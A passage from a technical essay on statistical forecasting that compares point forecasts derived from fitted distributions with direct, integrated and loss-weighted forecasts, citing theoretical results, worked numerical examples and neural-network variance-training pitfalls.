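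Fitting a distribution can help even when the noise is symmetric. The double-exponential distribution, for example, is symmetric but has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. If the noise follows this distribution, the maximum likelihood estimate of the centre is the sample median, which has half the variance of the sample average. A forecaster who knows the noise has this shape should therefore train on absolute error, even if the forecasts will be judged by squared error.

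### When some records are noisier than others

A forecaster can also use a fitted distribution to identify the more reliable records. Suppose half of n records have a noise variance of 1, the other half have a noise variance of 25, and both groups have the same mean. The plain average minimises squared error on the data, and its variance is the average of the two noise variances divided by n, or 13/n.

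The negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution with variance σᵢ² contains the term (yᵢ − μ)²/(2σᵢ²). Maximising the likelihood therefore weights each record by 1/σᵢ², so a quiet record counts 25 times as much as a noisy one. The variance of the weighted average is

$$\frac{1}{\tfrac n2\cdot 1+\tfrac n2\cdot\tfrac1{25}}=\frac{1.92}{n}.$$

Treating all records alike, despite their difference in noise, gives 6.8 times the optimal variance. Discarding the noisy half would give a variance of 2/n, only 4% above the optimum.

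A forecaster usually has to estimate the two variances. With two large groups, this loses almost no accuracy, but if the noise changes with the season, the price and the store, she needs a model of how it changes. A distribution whose spread can depend on these factors includes such a model, and fitting it by maximum likelihood automatically gives less weight to noisier observations.

### Results for finite samples

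The Cramér-Rao argument holds only as the amount of data goes to infinity, so Awasthi and colleagues wanted guarantees for a fixed amount. They compare maximum likelihood with any other method, including those that can't be computed in practice.

In the simplest version of their theorem, the true distribution f belongs to a finite family 𝓕. The forecaster wants some property π(f), such as its mean. She observes a dataset z, and f_z is the member of the family that gives z the highest probability. Suppose a rival estimator π̂ comes within ε of the right answer except with probability δ, whichever member of the family is true. Then

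$$\Pr\big(\|\pi(f)-\pi(f_z)\|\ge 2\epsilon\big)\le(|\mathcal F|+1)\,\delta.$$

Maximum likelihood is thus accurate to within twice the rival's margin of error, but its probability of failure can be larger by a factor of roughly the size of the family. If the family has 1,000 members and the rival fails on one dataset in a million, maximum likelihood misses by twice that margin or more on at most about one in a thousand.

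To prove this, suppose the rival's answer is within ε of both the truth and the maximum likelihood answer. Then those two are within 2ε of each other. The rival's answer is ε or more from the truth with probability at most δ, so we still need to bound the probability of the datasets on which it differs from the maximum likelihood answer by ε or more. Each such dataset z is at least as probable under f_z as under the true f, because f_z is the member of the family that makes z most probable. The rival would also fail on z if f_z were the truth. Since the rival fails with probability at most δ under any one member of the family, summing over all members bounds the total probability of these datasets by |𝓕|δ.

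Families with continuous parameters have infinitely many members. For these, Awasthi and colleagues choose a finite set of distributions that comes close to every member, which widens the margin from 2ε to 3ε. They apply the result to linear regression with d coefficients under squared error. If some estimator has an excess loss of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, maximum likelihood matches it up to a factor of roughly log n. This requires that the log-likelihood be well curved and that the number of coefficients stay fixed as data accumulate. If that number grows with the data, maximum likelihood can be suboptimal.

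With 10,000 records, log n is about 9, so the theorem rules out very poor results from maximum likelihood, but its bound is too loose to show gains like the factor of 1.6 for a 90% quantile.

The first application is to counts. Outcome yᵢ has a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the mean is a linear function of the known facts. The target is squared error, so the direct forecaster uses least squares. Awasthi and colleagues bound her excess loss by a multiple of μ_max(d + log(1/δ))/n when the largest mean count, μ_max, is big, and by a multiple of (d + log(1/δ))²/n otherwise. Their bound for maximum likelihood is, up to logarithmic factors,

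$$\|\theta^*\|^2\,\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)\,\frac{d}{n},$$

where θ* holds the true coefficients and λ_max(Σ) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of the known facts. The largest count no longer appears, and d² has become d.

The comparison is between upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error. The new leading factor can also be large, because it is at least the average of the squared mean counts. If every product sells about 100 units, that factor is at least 10,000, while μ_max is 100. The comparison favors maximum likelihood when most counts are small and a few are very large.

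With a single known fact, the evidence is stronger. Let xᵢ be a store's footfall and θxᵢ its expected sales. Least squares estimates θ by Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ², and maximum likelihood by total sales over total footfall, Σyᵢ/Σxᵢ. Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound for least squares to set against the upper bound for maximum likelihood. The ratio of the two excess losses is

$$\frac{\big(\sum x_i^3\big)\big(\sum x_i\big)}{\big(\sum x_i^2\big)^2},$$

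which is never below 1. For a chain with 10,000 small shops and ten hypermarkets that each have 100 times a shop's footfall, the ratio is 9.1. The hypermarkets account for 91% of the weight in the least-squares estimate and 9% of the weight in the other, although they supply only 9% of the sales.

The other application is to Pareto distributions, whose heavy tails occasionally produce huge outcomes. Awasthi and colleagues call their bound an excess loss, but its leading term equals the variance of the noise, so it makes sense only as a bound on total loss. The part above the noise shrinks like d²/n, up to logarithms, but its dependence on the failure probability δ matters more. The error grows with log(1/δ) for maximum likelihood, but it can grow with √(1/δ) for least squares on heavy-tailed data, because one huge outcome in an unlucky dataset can shift the least-squares fit a long way. Reducing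 δ from 1% to 0.01% doubles log(1/δ) and multiplies √(1/δ) by ten.

The Pareto case also shows how much a strong assumption can improve accuracy. If every outcome has the same Pareto distribution and the forecaster knows its tail exponent b, the maximum likelihood estimate of the mean is b/(b − 1) times the smallest record. With b = 5 and 100 records, its typical error is 0.3% of the mean, against 2.6% for the sample average. But the estimate relies entirely on the distribution having an exact lower limit, and a single record mistyped as nearly zero would make the estimate nearly zero too.

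### Learning a whole distribution to find its mean

A separate line of theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. A standard program predicts the average cost of each action by least squares and picks the action with the lowest prediction. Since 2017, researchers have also trained programs to predict the whole distribution of the cost. These "distributional" programs use only the mean of that distribution to choose actions, yet they often perform better. In *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) called this a "seemingly roundabout way of learning the mean" and set out to explain why it works.

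One explanation is a small-loss bound, a guarantee that tightens when the best available choices have low losses. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) explains it in a simpler setting, where the forecaster doesn't have to learn by trial and error. She has n past cases and knows the loss every action would have led to in each, on a scale from 0 to 1. She uses the facts of a case to predict the mean loss of each action, then chooses the action with the lowest prediction. The table gives the guaranteed rate at which the average extra loss from her choices shrinks as n grows.

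| Training loss | Worst case | Best choices cost almost nothing | Costs hardly vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Cross-entropy on the mean | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Negative log-likelihood of the whole distribution | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n |

Going from 100 cases to 10,000 cuts 1/√n by a factor of ten and 1/n by a factor of a hundred. The cross-entropy loss, −y log x − (1 − y) log(1 − x), has its lowest expected value when x is the mean of y, so a forecaster who trains on it is still making a direct forecast.

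The rates follow from an inequality about two distributions p and q on the interval from 0 to 1. Write p̄ and q̄ for their means, σ(p) for the standard deviation of p, and h for the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Then

$$|\bar p-\bar q|\le 6\,\sigma(p)\,h(p,q)+8\,h^2(p,q),\qquad h^2(p,q)=\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)}\big)^2dy.$$

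Let p be the true distribution, q the fitted one, and h the Hellinger distance between them. The error in the fitted mean is at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to σ(p)h and the other to h², where σ(p) is the standard deviation of p. With n samples, maximum likelihood makes h² shrink like 1/n, so h shrinks like 1/√n. If the outcome is noisy, the first term dominates and the error falls like 1/√n. If σ(p) is close to zero, only the second term is left and the error falls like 1/n. At h = 0.01, the error is at most 0.019 when σ(p) is 0.3 and 0.0014 when it is 0.01.

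Least squares can miss these faster rates, as a counterexample from Foster and Krishnamurthy shows. The example has 10,000 cases. In the common situation, action A has a loss of 1 with probability 1/80,000 and 0 otherwise, and action B always has a loss of 1/800. In a rare situation, which arises once in 10,000 cases, A's loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and B's is ½. The forecaster must choose between the correct formula for the mean losses and a wrong one, which puts A's mean loss at 1/400 in the common situation and 0 in the rare one.

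There is about a 16% chance that the rare situation comes up once and A costs nothing, there and everywhere else. The correct formula predicted ½ in the rare case, so its squared error there is 0.25. The wrong formula's errors in all the other cases add up to only 0.06, so least squares selects it. The forecaster then chooses B in the common situation, and the average cost is about 21 times the lowest possible. Cross-entropy gives the correct formula a loss of 0.8 and the wrong one a loss of 25, because it penalizes predicting 1/400 when the truth is close to zero much more severely. Squared error treats the 50/50 outcome in the rare case and the near-certain outcomes elsewhere as equally noisy.

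Small-loss bounds do not help if every action costs about ½, even when the costs are highly predictable. In *More Benefits of Being Distributional*, Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024) proved second-order bounds, which depend on the variance of the cost rather than its mean. For costs between 0 and 1, the variance never exceeds the mean, so a second-order bound implies a small-loss bound, apart from a worse constant. They present maximum likelihood as an alternative to regression weighted by estimated variances, which is hard to analyze beyond linear formulas.

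In the simpler setting, the second-order bound on the average extra cost is a constant times

$$r+\sqrt{r\,\big(\sigma^2(\hat\pi)+\sigma^2(\pi^*)\big)},\qquad r=\frac An\,\ln\frac{A\,|\mathcal P|}{\delta},$$

where A is the number of actions, |𝒫| the number of candidate distributions, and σ²(π̂) and σ²(π*) the variances of the cost under the forecaster's choices and under the best ones. Predictable best choices are not enough for the fast rate, because her own choices have to be predictable too. Wang and colleagues remove this condition in their survey by selecting, among the distributions that fit almost as well as the best, the one with the highest predicted minimum cost. The search is manageable for one-step choices, but for sequences of choices it is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

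These bounds assume that the candidates include the true distribution for every case, whereas the bounds for least squares and cross-entropy assume only that they include the true mean. Meeting this stronger assumption may require many more candidates, which weakens the guarantee.

Small-loss bounds alone are a weaker reason to learn distributions, since cross-entropy on the mean also achieves them. The 2023 bound for one-step choices has the same dependence on the number of actions and the lowest achievable cost as Foster and Krishnamurthy's earlier bound for cross-entropy. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues prove that the mean absolute error of the predicted values is a better guide than their mean squared error to how far the resulting choices fall short of the best, and that cross-entropy is better suited than squared loss to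 reducing this absolute error.

### Recovering the gain without a distribution

The mean minimises every expected Bregman loss, so a direct forecaster can train on one Bregman loss and be judged by another. The loss generated by a convex function ψ has slope ψ″(x)(x − y) at forecast x and outcome y, so ψ″(x) weights each record's error. The best weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise, so the best training loss depends on how that variance changes with the mean.

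| Training loss | Weight ψ″(x) | Efficient weighting if the variance is |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | constant | the same in every case |
| Poisson, x − y log x | 1/x | proportional to the mean |
| QLIKE, y/x + log x | 1/x² | proportional to the squared mean |
| Cross-entropy | 1/(x(1 − x)) | proportional to x(1 − x), as for yes-or-no outcomes |

For the shops and hypermarkets, training on the Poisson loss gives total sales divided by total footfall, the same estimate as maximum likelihood. The forecaster recovers the whole factor of 9.1 without having to believe that sales follow a Poisson distribution.

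In *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984) studied estimators that maximise a likelihood from a family that may not contain the true distribution. They found a necessary and sufficient condition for such an estimator to converge to the correct mean even when the family is wrong. They also derived a lower bound on the estimator's variance and showed that a forecaster can reach it with consistent estimates of the parameters that govern the variance. In a companion paper, Monfort and colleagues applied the method to Poisson models with specification errors and obtained consistent estimates without specifying the distribution of the disturbances.

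Wrong weights make a direct forecast somewhat less efficient, but it still converges on the mean if the forecaster's formula can express the mean. A forecast derived from the wrong distribution family may never converge on it, however much data is used.

Weighting cannot recover all of the extra accuracy, however. If all the records share one mean, the sample average minimizes every Bregman loss, so none of them can achieve the factor of 4.5 for a lognormal mean at s = 2. A gap remains even when the mean depends on known facts that differ between cases. Suppose the mean is an exponential function of those facts and the noise is lognormal with s = 2. QLIKE has the ideal weights for this case, but the variance of each slope coefficient is still 13 times what regression on the logarithm of the outcome would give. The extra accuracy comes from knowing the shape of the noise, and no loss for the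 mean alone contains that information.

The same pattern holds for quantiles. *Characterizing M-estimators* (2022) shows which losses can be used to train a direct forecaster, by linking the losses that recover a correct formula to the consistent losses used to evaluate forecasts. For the α quantile, these are the generalised piecewise linear losses, with g′(x) as the weight. *The Efficiency Gap* (Dimitriadis, Fissler and Ziegel, 2020) shows that the most efficient choice makes the weight proportional to the outcome's density at the quantile, so records count for more where outcomes cluster tightly around the quantile.

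If the noise in the two groups with variances 1 and 25 is normal, their common mean is also their common median, so the same number is the best forecast under both squared and absolute error.

| Estimate of the common centre | Variance, as a multiple of 1/n |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.0 |
| Plain median | 4.4 |
| Median weighted by density | 3.0 |
| Average weighted by 1/variance, or fitted normals | 1.9 |

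If a forecaster is judged by absolute error, weighting lowers the variance from 4.4 to 3.0. Reducing it to 1.9, a further factor of π/2, requires knowing that the noise is normal. If she is judged by squared error, weighting closes the whole gap. In both cases she needs the variance or density for each record, so she still has to model part of the distribution.

Training for several summaries at once is harder. A forecaster who wants the 5% and 95% quantiles could use estimating equations, which set the parameters so that chosen averages equal zero, such as the share of outcomes below each quantile minus its target. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that for a single summary this is no more powerful than minimising a loss. For two quantiles, every consistent loss is a sum of separate losses, one for each, so minimising it cannot take into account that an outcome below the 5% quantile is always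 below the 95% quantile, as estimating equations can.

The loss-based method often has the larger variance. In linear models with separate coefficients for the two quantiles, it can match the best estimating equations only if the ratio of the densities at the two quantiles is the same in every case. The ratio stays constant when only the scale of the noise changes, but generally not when its shape changes too. The same gap affects value-at-risk and expected shortfall, for which Dimitriadis and colleagues propose two losses that are efficient in some realistic situations. One of these losses needs very few preliminary estimates.

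The most ambitious attempt to do without a distribution is a "betting loss" for outcomes between 0 and 1. Li and Jun (2025), in *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss*, test each candidate formula f by letting an opponent bet against it with another formula h. On each record the opponent's money is multiplied by

$$1+(y-f(x))\cdot\text{stake},$$

where x stands for the facts of the case and the stake is proportional to h(x) − f(x), with a cap of at most ¼ in either direction. If f gives the true mean, every bet is fair and no opponent can expect to profit. If f is too low where h is higher, the opponent tends to win. The forecaster picks the formula against which the most successful opponent gains least.

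Li and Jun prove that the average absolute error of the chosen formula satisfies a second-order bound. They assume only that the true mean is among the candidates, and they do not model the variance or the distribution. But the bound depends on the average variance. In the two-group example that average is 13, which is also the figure for the plain average, so the bound does not guarantee the gain from weighting the quiet records more heavily. The method is also hard to compute, because the forecaster has to find the best opponent, stake and cap for every candidate formula.

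## What happens when the fitted distribution is wrong

Vladimir Vapnik gave the best-known argument for direct forecasts in *Statistical Learning Theory* (1998). He advised anyone with limited information to solve the problem at hand directly, and never to solve a more general problem as an intermediate step, because the information may be enough for the direct solution but not for the general one. When a forecaster needs only the 90% quantile, for example, errors in fitting the rest of the predictive distribution can distort that quantile.

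The advice is strongest when the forecaster has to learn the distribution's whole shape from her data. She can make this easier by assuming the shape belongs to a parametric family, but that assumption may be false.

Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan studied the same trade-off for classifiers in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001). Naive Bayes models how the known facts are distributed within each category, while logistic regression models only the probability of each category given the facts. With plenty of data, logistic regression does at least as well. With little data, naive Bayes often does better because it needs fewer cases to approach its limiting error, even though that limit is higher.

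### A bias that more data do not remove

As data accumulate, maximum likelihood settles on the member of the family with the highest expected log-likelihood:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{KL}}=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb E[\log p(Y;\theta)].$$

If the family contains the true distribution, this is the true one. If not, it is a compromise that fits the outcomes as a whole, and the forecast derived from it may miss the ideal number by a fixed amount, the bias. Write v/n for the variance of a forecast fitted to n records. Its mean squared distance from the ideal number is then bias² + v/n. A direct forecast of a single number has no bias in large samples, so the derived forecast is more accurate only while

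$$n<\frac{v_{\text{direct}}-v_{\text{derived}}}{\text{bias}^2}.$$

Suppose the minutes between customers follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and a forecaster fits a normal distribution. The exponential also has a standard deviation of 1, so as the sample size n grows, her fitted mean and standard deviation both approach 1 and her derived quantile approaches 1 + z, where z is the standard normal quantile. The variance of her derived quantile is about (1 + 2z + 2z²)/n, which is larger than for normal data because a few long waits raise both estimates together.

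| Forecast | True value | From the fitted normal | v, direct | v, derived | Derived forecast wins until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | never |
| 90% quantile | 2.30 | 2.28 | 9 | 6.85 | about 4,900 records |
| 99% quantile | 4.61 | 3.33 | 99 | 16.5 | about 50 records |

For the median, the two forecasts have the same variance, so the forecaster accepts a bias of 0.31 and gains nothing from it. Her expected absolute error stays 6% above the minimum no matter how much data she collects.

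For the 90% quantile, the wrong distribution gives the better forecast until she has thousands of records. This is because the quantiles of the two distributions happen to cross at about the 89.5% level, so the bias at 90% is only 0.02. Even with unlimited data, that bias raises the expected pinball loss by 0.01%.

At the 99% quantile, the derived forecast has a bias of 1.28, which raises the expected pinball loss by 29%. The break-even points in the table are large-sample approximations, and the last one is rough. With fifty records, the direct forecast is the largest record, and its mean squared error is 1.64, not the 1.98 that the approximation gives. The derived forecast's squared bias is also 1.64, and its variance adds to that, so the direct forecast already has the lower mean squared error.

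A low variance is no evidence that the family is right. An exponential distribution fitted to the same data has no bias, and its v at the 90% quantile is 5.3, lower than the normal's. At the 99% quantile its v is 21.2, higher than the normal's 16.5, but the normal's estimate there is biased.

Under squared error, fitting a normal distribution to data that aren't normal does no harm, because the fitted mean is the sample average, which is also the direct forecast. How much a wrong shape matters depends on the target loss, and a distribution that gives a good 90% quantile may be useless for the 99% quantile.

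### What an integrated forecast can repair

The integrated forecast keeps the family but chooses the parameters by the target loss. Let x_θ be the optimal point forecast under the distribution with parameters θ. The forecaster picks

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(x_\theta,y_i)$$

and reports the corresponding forecast. In the exponential example, she would move the normal until its 90% quantile gave the lowest pinball loss on the data. She would end up with the direct forecast, since the normal can be moved to put its 90% quantile anywhere. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove a version of this for correct families. If parameters and decisions correspond one to one near the truth, the integrated and direct methods have the same regret in large samples. They differ when a few parameters have to supply many forecasts.

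In that 2023 paper, the result for wrong families is simple to prove. As data accumulate, the regret of the direct method falls to zero. The regrets of the other two approach fixed values, which satisfy

$$\kappa_{\text{derived}}\ \ge\ \kappa_{\text{integrated}}\ \ge\ 0.$$

The integrated method finds the member of the family with the lowest expected target loss, so the member with the highest expected likelihood can't do better. The direct method can choose forecasts that no member of the family would produce. The inequalities allow ties, as with the mean in the exponential example.

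One experiment concerns a retailer who stocks five products. Each unit she is short costs 5 and each unit left over costs 1, so the best order for each product is the 5/6 quantile of its demand. Demand for product j is normal with mean θj and standard deviation 1, where θ = 3. The retailer knows that the means are proportional to j but has to estimate θ. In one version she has the right standard deviations, and in the other she wrongly believes that they are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for products 1 to 5.

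The experiment used 10 to 50 observations and 50 repetitions. The derived method had the lowest regret and the direct method the highest when the standard deviations were right, and the order reversed when they were wrong. This was true at every sample size. The paper shows the regrets only in charts, but large-sample theory gives their approximate sizes for this design:

| Method | Average regret, right standard deviations | Regret that remains, wrong standard deviations |
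|---|---|---|
| Derived | 0.75/n | 7.61 |
| Integrated | 1.67/n | 6.83 |
| Direct | 8.34/n | 0 |

For comparison, the lowest possible expected cost is 7.50 for all five products together. (The estimate of θ in the paper's appendix divides average total demand by 15, which is not quite maximum likelihood and gives 0.92/n instead of 0.75/n.)

When the distribution family is right, the direct method's regret is 11 times the derived method's, for two reasons. The direct method estimates five unrelated order quantities while the integrated method estimates one multiplier, which accounts for a factor of 5. The integrated method estimates that multiplier from pinball loss while the derived method uses the fact that the noise is normally distributed, which accounts for a further factor of 2.2.

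When the standard deviations are wrong, the derived method still estimates θ correctly but sets the wrong safety stock. The retailer should order 0.97 units above mean demand for each product, but she adds 4.84 for product 1 and 3.87 for product 2, and her total cost doubles. The integrated method compensates by lowering θ to about 2.85, which reduces the excess for the first four products but leaves product 5 short, so it removes only a tenth of the regret. The direct method does not use these standard deviations, and its average regret with ten observations is about 0.8.

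The integrated method can do much better when the wrong family can still match the quantile the retailer needs. In another of their experiments, demand is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are known facts. The retailer wrongly assumes a uniform distribution between zero and an upper limit that is linear in the same facts. Her best order under that distribution is five sixths of the limit. The true 5/6 quantile is 2.97 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, so she orders correctly if she sets the limit to 3.56 + 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂, which the integrated method can find. Her distribution would still be badly wrong, since it rules out the largest demands, but her forecasts would be right. Maximum likelihood cannot choose this limit if any recorded demand exceeds it, so a few unusually large demands determine every derived forecast.

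Known facts also complicate the case for direct forecasts. If no two past cases share the same facts, an unrestricted formula can match every past outcome exactly yet be useless for new cases. The forecaster therefore has to restrict the formula, for example to straight lines. If the true quantile does not follow a straight line, her direct forecast has a permanent bias too. For this reason, Elmachtoub and colleagues leave the direct method out of their theoretical comparison of methods that use known facts. The guarantee that the direct method's regret falls to zero then depends on an assumption about the formula, just as the derived method depends on an assumption about the distribution.

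### Families that are only slightly wrong

According to the 2023 theory, with unlimited data the derived method ranks first if the family is exactly right, but it can rank last if the family is even slightly wrong. Real families are nearly always slightly wrong and real samples are finite, so a forecaster needs to know how the method ranks under those conditions.

Elmachtoub and colleagues explored this by moving the retailer's assumed standard deviations gradually from the wrong values to the right ones. She assumes a standard deviation of γ + (1 − γ)(6 − j) for product j, which is correct for every product when γ = 1. The derived method did best when γ was close to 1, and the order gradually reversed as γ fell. When γ is 0.9, she assumes standard deviations of 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. The table below gives large-sample approximations to the average regrets for this case, with the lowest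 figure in each row in bold.

| Observations | Derived | Integrated | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **0.26** | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.21 | **0.20** | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.16 | **0.08** |

The derived method is best up to about 24 observations, the integrated method between about 24 and about 45, and the direct method beyond that. Assuming a standard deviation up to 40% too high is therefore harmless, or worth tolerating, with a dozen observations, but harmful with a hundred.

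Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, worked out a general theory of this middle ground. They let the true distribution differ from a member p of the family by a small tilt, so that its density is approximately

$$p(y)\,\big(1+t\,u(y)\big),\qquad t=n^{-\alpha}.$$

The function u describes the direction of the error, meaning which outcomes are more or less common than the family implies, and t describes its size. The error shrinks as the sample grows, and it shrinks faster when α is larger. This shrinkage is a mathematical device that statisticians use to study cases where the error and the sampling noise are similar in size. If the error stayed fixed, those cases would disappear as n goes to infinity.

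Sampling noise shrinks like 1/√n, so the results depend on whether α is above or below ½.

| Size of the error | Bias | Variance | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, α > ½ | negligible for all three | lowest for derived | derived |
| Balanced, α = ½ | lowest for direct | lowest for derived | depends on the case |
| Severe, α < ½ | lowest for direct | negligible beside the bias | direct |

The integrated method is in the middle wherever the table ranks the three methods. For a single forecast in the balanced case, the average regret multiplied by n approaches

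$$\tfrac12 V\,(v+b^2),$$

where V is the curvature of the expected loss at its minimum, v is n times the forecast's variance and b is √n times its bias. Going from the derived to the integrated to the direct method, v rises or stays the same while b² falls or stays the same. Their sum can be lowest for any of the three.

Lan and colleagues tested the theory on a stocking problem like the retailer's, with the two costs swapped and α set to 2, 0.5 and 0.1. With fifty observations, for instance, those α values give t values of 0.0004, 0.14 and 0.68. In both directions of error they tried, the derived method had the lowest regret at α = 2, the integrated method at 0.5 and the direct method at 0.1. The theory does not guarantee that the integrated method wins in the balanced case, and another design could produce a different winner.

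A forecaster cannot look up her own α, because she has one dataset and one fixed error. She can instead make the comparison that underlies it, between n × bias² and the difference in v. For the 90% quantile in the exponential example, the difference in v is 2.15. The same error is mild with 100 records, where n × bias² is 0.04, and severe with 100,000, where it is 44.

The companion paper *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares only the derived and integrated methods, but for finite samples. It splits each method's regret into a part that remains as the sample size n grows, a part that shrinks like 1/√n and a part that shrinks like 1/n. The integrated method is at least as good as the derived method on the first two parts, a result the paper calls a "universal double benefit".

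The integrated method's advantage on the permanent part is the inequality between the two values of κ. Its other advantage comes from the slope of the expected loss. Its parameters converge to the point within the family where expected target loss is lowest. The slope there is zero, so a small estimation error has only a second-order effect. The derived method's parameters converge to the point of highest expected likelihood, where the slope is usually not zero, so a small error can raise or lower the expected loss in direct proportion. This makes the derived method's regret less predictable without changing its average much. In the example with γ = 0.9 and 1,000 observations, the standard deviation of the regret is about 0.011 for the derived method and 0.002 for the integrated one.

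If the family is nearly right, the derived method can still do better on the remaining part because its estimates vary less. The 2025 paper proves that very large regrets are then less likely with the derived method, apart from an error term that disappears as the sample grows. This term shrinks slowly. For a family with one parameter, it is a constant times (1 + log n)^¾/n^¼, and that factor is still 0.57 with 10,000 observations. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the comparison but little information about samples of ordinary size.

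The 2023 paper stresses that the derived method can be preferable when the family is rich enough. The 2025 paper, which shares several authors with it, calls any advantage of the derived method under a wrong family relatively minor and limited to restrictive settings. The retailer's example fits both descriptions. When the assumed standard deviations are somewhat wrong, the derived method leads the integrated one by 0.06 at ten observations, and the lead is gone by 24. A forecaster with little data may reasonably care about that lead.

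Enlarging the family to remove the bias can also increase the variance. Elmachtoub and colleagues warn that a correct family may need many parameters, especially in problems with many variables, and that estimating them all can add more error from variance than it removes from bias. A small family that is slightly wrong may then give the better forecast.

### Errors that do no harm

The direction of an error in the fitted distribution can matter more than its size. Lan and colleagues show that the bias of a derived forecast depends on how far the error's direction, u, overlaps with the difference between the derived and direct methods' responses to a single extra record. If the two methods respond identically, an error in any direction causes no bias. For example, fitting a normal distribution to data that are not normal does not bias a forecast of the mean, because both methods use the sample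 average.

They also give a condition that can be checked without knowing the loss function. The tilt must change the density in the same way as a small change in one of the family's parameters. Maximum likelihood then absorbs the tilt by adjusting that parameter, and the remaining bias is negligible compared with the sampling noise.

In one example, the fitted family is normal with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. The true density is proportional to 1 + ty times the standard normal density, or zero where 1 + ty is negative. It is not normal for any positive t, but for small t it is close to a normal density with mean t. With t = 0.1, the true 90% quantile is 1.375, while the derived forecast approaches 1.382 as the sample grows. This bias is about 0.006, and the direct forecast needs about 50,000 observations to become more accurate than the derived one.

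A tilt of the same size in another direction makes the derived forecast much worse. Suppose the true density is instead proportional to [1 + t(y² − 1)/√2] times the standard normal density, again with t = 0.1. The tilt is as large as before by the usual measure, the average of (tu)², but it spreads the outcomes out, and the family has no parameter for spread. The true 90% quantile rises to 1.373, while the derived forecast stays at 1.282. The direct forecast beats the derived one after about 260 observations.

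The forecaster could remove most of this second bias by estimating the variance as well as the mean. She should choose a family with parameters for the features of the distribution that affect her point forecast, since a good fit elsewhere matters less. For a high quantile, the family needs a separate parameter for the spread and often another for the tail.

### When a learned variance spoils the mean

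A richer family brings a danger of its own if the fitting procedure goes wrong. Many neural networks output a mean μ and a variance σ² for each case, and their developers train them by minimising the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution:

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Dividing the squared error by the variance σ² usefully gives less weight to noisy cases. But a large error may come from a poor estimate of the mean rather than from noise, and raising the variance lowers the loss either way. The slope of the loss with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ². If the variance has grown to match a squared error of e², the size of this slope is 1/e, so larger errors lead to weaker corrections. Under squared error, the correction grows in proportion to e.

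Suppose half the cases have a mean of 0 and the other half a mean of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The model must give both groups the same mean but can give them different variances. Training on squared error gives a mean of 0.5. Maximizing the likelihood gives a mean of about 0.01 or, by symmetry, about 0.99. At 0.01, the fitted distribution describes the first group almost perfectly but treats the second group's distance from that mean as noise, giving it a standard deviation of 0.99 instead of 0.1. The mean squared error is then 0.50, nearly double the 0.26 from training on squared error.

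A neural network is usually flexible enough to separate the two groups eventually, but early in training it may fit one group well and the other badly. By then the fitted variance for the second group has risen to about 1. Its cases therefore influence the mean about a hundredth as much as they would with the correct variance, and the fit to them can almost stop improving.

Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) by training a network on a simple sine curve with very little noise. After millions of updates, it still fitted only part of the curve. Their remedy multiplies each case's loss by σ^(2β), which is treated as a constant when computing the slope. Setting β to 0 leaves the likelihood unchanged, and setting it to 1 trains the mean exactly as squared error would.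 They recommended 0.5, which divides the error by σ instead of σ².

In the two-group example, β = 0.5 is the smallest value that reliably keeps the fit from ignoring one group. The influence of a badly fitted case then levels off as its error grows, instead of fading, and the only solution is a mean of 0.5. Setting β = 0.5 also keeps most of the efficiency gain when the noise does differ. In the earlier example with noise variances of 1 and 25, it gives the estimated mean a variance of 2.78/n, compared with 13/n under equal weighting and 1.92/n under ideal weighting.

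Andrew Stirn and colleagues separate the mean from the variance more strictly in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2023). They train the mean as if the network had no variance output. The mean should then be as accurate as that of an ordinary network trained on squared error, but it cannot be more accurate, because the method loses the benefit of giving noisier observations less weight. A simpler precaution is to hold the variance constant until the mean fits reasonably well.

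All three remedies depart from maximum likelihood for at least part of the training, so its efficiency guarantees no longer apply automatically. None of them is best in general. The ordinary likelihood may work well when the noise varies greatly and the mean is easy to learn, but protecting the fit of the mean matters more when the mean is hard to learn. Networks that output probabilities for bins, such as TabPFN, avoid this particular failure because they have no separate variance to divide the error by.

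## Evidence from demand and weather forecasting

Theory alone cannot show which method will give the better point forecast on real data. Experiments can help if both methods use the same data and comparable models.

### One fitted mixture against four direct networks

Awasthi and colleagues proved theorems on maximum likelihood and also ran an early test with neural networks, comparing point forecasts derived from a predictive distribution with direct estimates. Two of their four datasets contain daily product sales, one from Walmart (M5) and one from the South American grocery chain Favorita. The third has 730 daily counts of bicycle rentals, and the fourth has 36,733 hourly sensor readings from a gas turbine, which the network uses to predict nitrogen oxide emissions.

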